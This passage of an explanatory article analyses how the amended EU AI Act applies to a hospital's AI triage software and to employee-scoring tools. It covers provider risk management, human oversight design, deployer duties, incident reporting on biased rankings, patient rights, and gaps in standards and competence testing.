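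Triage software may also be a medical device, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. That could delay the duties that apply to it by eight months, but the amended Act has no explicit rule on which date applies to a system that fits both descriptions. The Commission may also limit some duties for products where other EU law already gives equal protection. For simplicity, we assume the hospital's triage system is not a medical device, so the duties for it start in December 2027.

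### Before the hospital buys it

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt measures against them. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and risks that emerge once hospitals use the system. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't prescribe a scale or formula.

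The provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. Under AI_TAF, a capable team can lower a risk rating while technical controls are still missing, but a provider could not use that rating to excuse a design fault it can fix.

Article 9 requires the company to give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and to the setting in which it presumes people will use the system. The company therefore designs for the user it expects. That might be a nurse with five years in emergency care and three minutes per patient, while the nurse on the night shift may be newly qualified and have one minute. Article 9 does not oblige the company to visit the ward or ask the staff. It also covers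 only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the hospital must still deal with a shortage of nurses.

The company must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so no independent body has to check that judgement before the triage system goes on sale.

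Article 14 covers design for human oversight. The system must enable the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The company can build these measures into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. For example, the screen could ask for the nurse's own ranking before it shows the software's. Article 14 allows this but does not require it, and the company might offer only a warning in the manual against automation bias. That would be weak protection, because the system in the Commission's experiment influenced recruiters and bankers even though they knew it could discriminate.

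The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover its performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". A company that has never tested its software on patients who need an interpreter may have no results to report for that group.

### In the emergency department

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define "support", which could include enough time for oversight, and the hospital is free to organise its own staff.

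Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must also send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when it becomes outdated.

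The AI Office, part of the Commission, must provide a questionnaire for these assessments. Since the Omnibus, a hospital can also refer to its existing data-protection assessment or copy the relevant parts. That saves work, but an assessment of how the hospital handles patients' data may contain little about a patient who waits too long.

Of these staff-related duties, only AI literacy already binds the hospital, and the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The EU's stated reason is that the stricter rule did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

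*AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that AI literacy includes the skills to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its risks. A hospital could probably satisfy the new literacy rule with a short course and no test. The Omnibus did not soften Article 26's separate requirement that overseers be competent, so from December 2027 the same course may not be enough for a nurse who oversees the hospital's triage system.

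### A nurse reports a pattern

Suppose the software relies on the notes that nurses type when patients arrive. Notes taken through an interpreter tend to be shorter, and the software ranks one in ten patients who use an interpreter as less urgent than they are. The department's 20 nurses each see five patients a day, and five of those 100 patients use an interpreter.

The department then has one such error every two days, but each nurse sees one only about every 40 shifts. A nurse who has seen it twice may think it's a coincidence. The hospital could find the pattern by combining reports from all 20 nurses or by searching the system's logs. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, during which about 90 of these errors would occur.

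Once the duties apply, this is what should happen:

| Who acts | What they must do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, during ordinary monitoring | Pass relevant findings to the provider | 26, 72 |
| Hospital, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use | 26 |
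| Hospital, if it identifies a serious incident | Immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority | 26 |
| Provider, once it knows of an unacceptable risk | Investigate the causes with the hospital and inform the authority | 20 |
| Provider, if the system breaks the Act's requirements | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, other hospitals | 20 |
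| Provider | Use the findings to reassess the system's risks | 9, 72 |
| Hospital | Update its impact assessment if the facts have changed | 27 |

This is closer to a complete feedback loop than anything in HRM or AI_TAF, because a report can lead to both a repair and a new assessment. The provider also receives reports from other hospitals, so it may recognise a pattern that no single hospital could see.

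The reporting process is weakest at the start, where these articles do not specify whom the nurse should tell or how quickly a manager must respond. The hospital's strictest duties begin when it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, so they may not begin if a manager never collects the nurses' reports. The general duty to monitor the system should prevent this, but only if the hospital does more than wait for complaints. Nobody has to reply to the nurse either, although employees in the phishing trial reported more when they heard back.

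The hospital also has to decide how bad the pattern is. Occasional errors are expected, but if the risk is unacceptable, the hospital has to suspend the software and rank patients without it. A death, serious harm to a patient's health, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights would be a serious incident. Errors that amounted to ethnic discrimination might therefore count even if no patient died or was seriously harmed.

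Checking for discrimination may require data on patients' ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The school platform's developers faced a similar problem when they had no demographic data for their fairness tests. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data will do. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not, however, require deployers to test for bias.

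### What patients can learn and contest

From December 2027, the hospital must tell patients that it is using the system to make or support decisions about them. Under Article 86, a patient significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the authority, including the nurse if the hospital ignores the reports.

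The Act gives patients no right to be consulted. The software company decides which remaining risks are acceptable, and the hospital decides which groups of patients to consider in its impact assessment. The Act's non-binding preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. People who have used an interpreter in an emergency department might have predicted the problem caused by short notes before the hospital bought the software.

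Patients whose scans go through the X-ray software would have even fewer rights. If that software is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the duty to inform patients, the right to an explanation and the impact assessment do not apply, because all three cover only the uses listed in Annex III. Other laws on medical care and data protection may provide some of these protections.

### Scoring employees' traits

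Whether the AI Act covers HRM's personality scores depends on how a firm produces them. A paper questionnaire is not an AI system, because the legal definition requires a machine that infers how to produce its output. A spreadsheet that averages the answers by a fixed rule probably isn't one either. The Act's rules on high-risk systems would therefore not cover the clinic's user profiles if the clinic worked them out by hand.

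Data protection law would still apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both data on computers and paper records in an organised filing system, such as HRM's inventory of names and scores. The clinic would need a legal basis for collecting the scores, and employees' consent is a doubtful one because they may not feel free to refuse. It would also have to tell staff what it was doing, let them see their own data, and collect only what it needed. The need is hard to show for traits such as openness, which predict secure behaviour only weakly. A record of who has completed phishing training would be much easier to justify.

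Suppose the clinic buys software that reads employees' emails and uses AI to infer how careful and resilient they are. Annex III lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, so this software would be high-risk from December 2027. Some listed systems are not considered high-risk if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. But a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk.

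The clinic would then have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the software. It would also need competent people to oversee the software, as the hospital does for triage. An ordinary private company would not have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 27, even if the scores could affect someone's career. The Act does not impose a general duty to consult the workers, but it lets EU countries keep or introduce laws that protect them better.

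Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A firm cannot assume that software judging employees' resilience from stress in their voices is lawful because it is labelled cybersecurity. The article also bans certain AI scores based on behaviour or personality when they lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. An employer might break this rule by using such a score, produced for security, to decide who gets a company flat.

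### Who decides that an overseer is competent?

Harmonised standards could make many of these duties more concrete. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system meets the relevant standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management for AI providers. The others were still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for risk management or human oversight. Commission guidance on monitoring after sale, including a voluntary template, is due by September 2027, three months before the duties for triage systems begin.

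Another gap in Article 26 is that it requires competent overseers without specifying how to measure competence. The provider has to test its software against thresholds it set in advance, but the hospital does not have to test whether its nurses notice wrong rankings. The impact assessment must describe the oversight measures but does not have to show that they work. A hospital could submit its trustSense score as evidence, though nobody has shown that the score measures oversight.

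Official guidance does not yet address this criticism. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties will come later, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026). The Omnibus requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its future guidelines but sets no deadline for that part.

The Act requires tests for software but lets the provider choose metrics that fit the system's purpose. There is a reasonable case for leaving "competence" similarly open, since a triage nurse and a recruiter need different knowledge and a single EU exam would suit neither. The Commission could therefore recommend the same approach for people, with a required test that each deployer adapts to the job. Before using the triage system, the hospital would set its own pass mark for a test with planted errors, run the test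 under the time pressure of a normal shift and put the results in its impact assessment.
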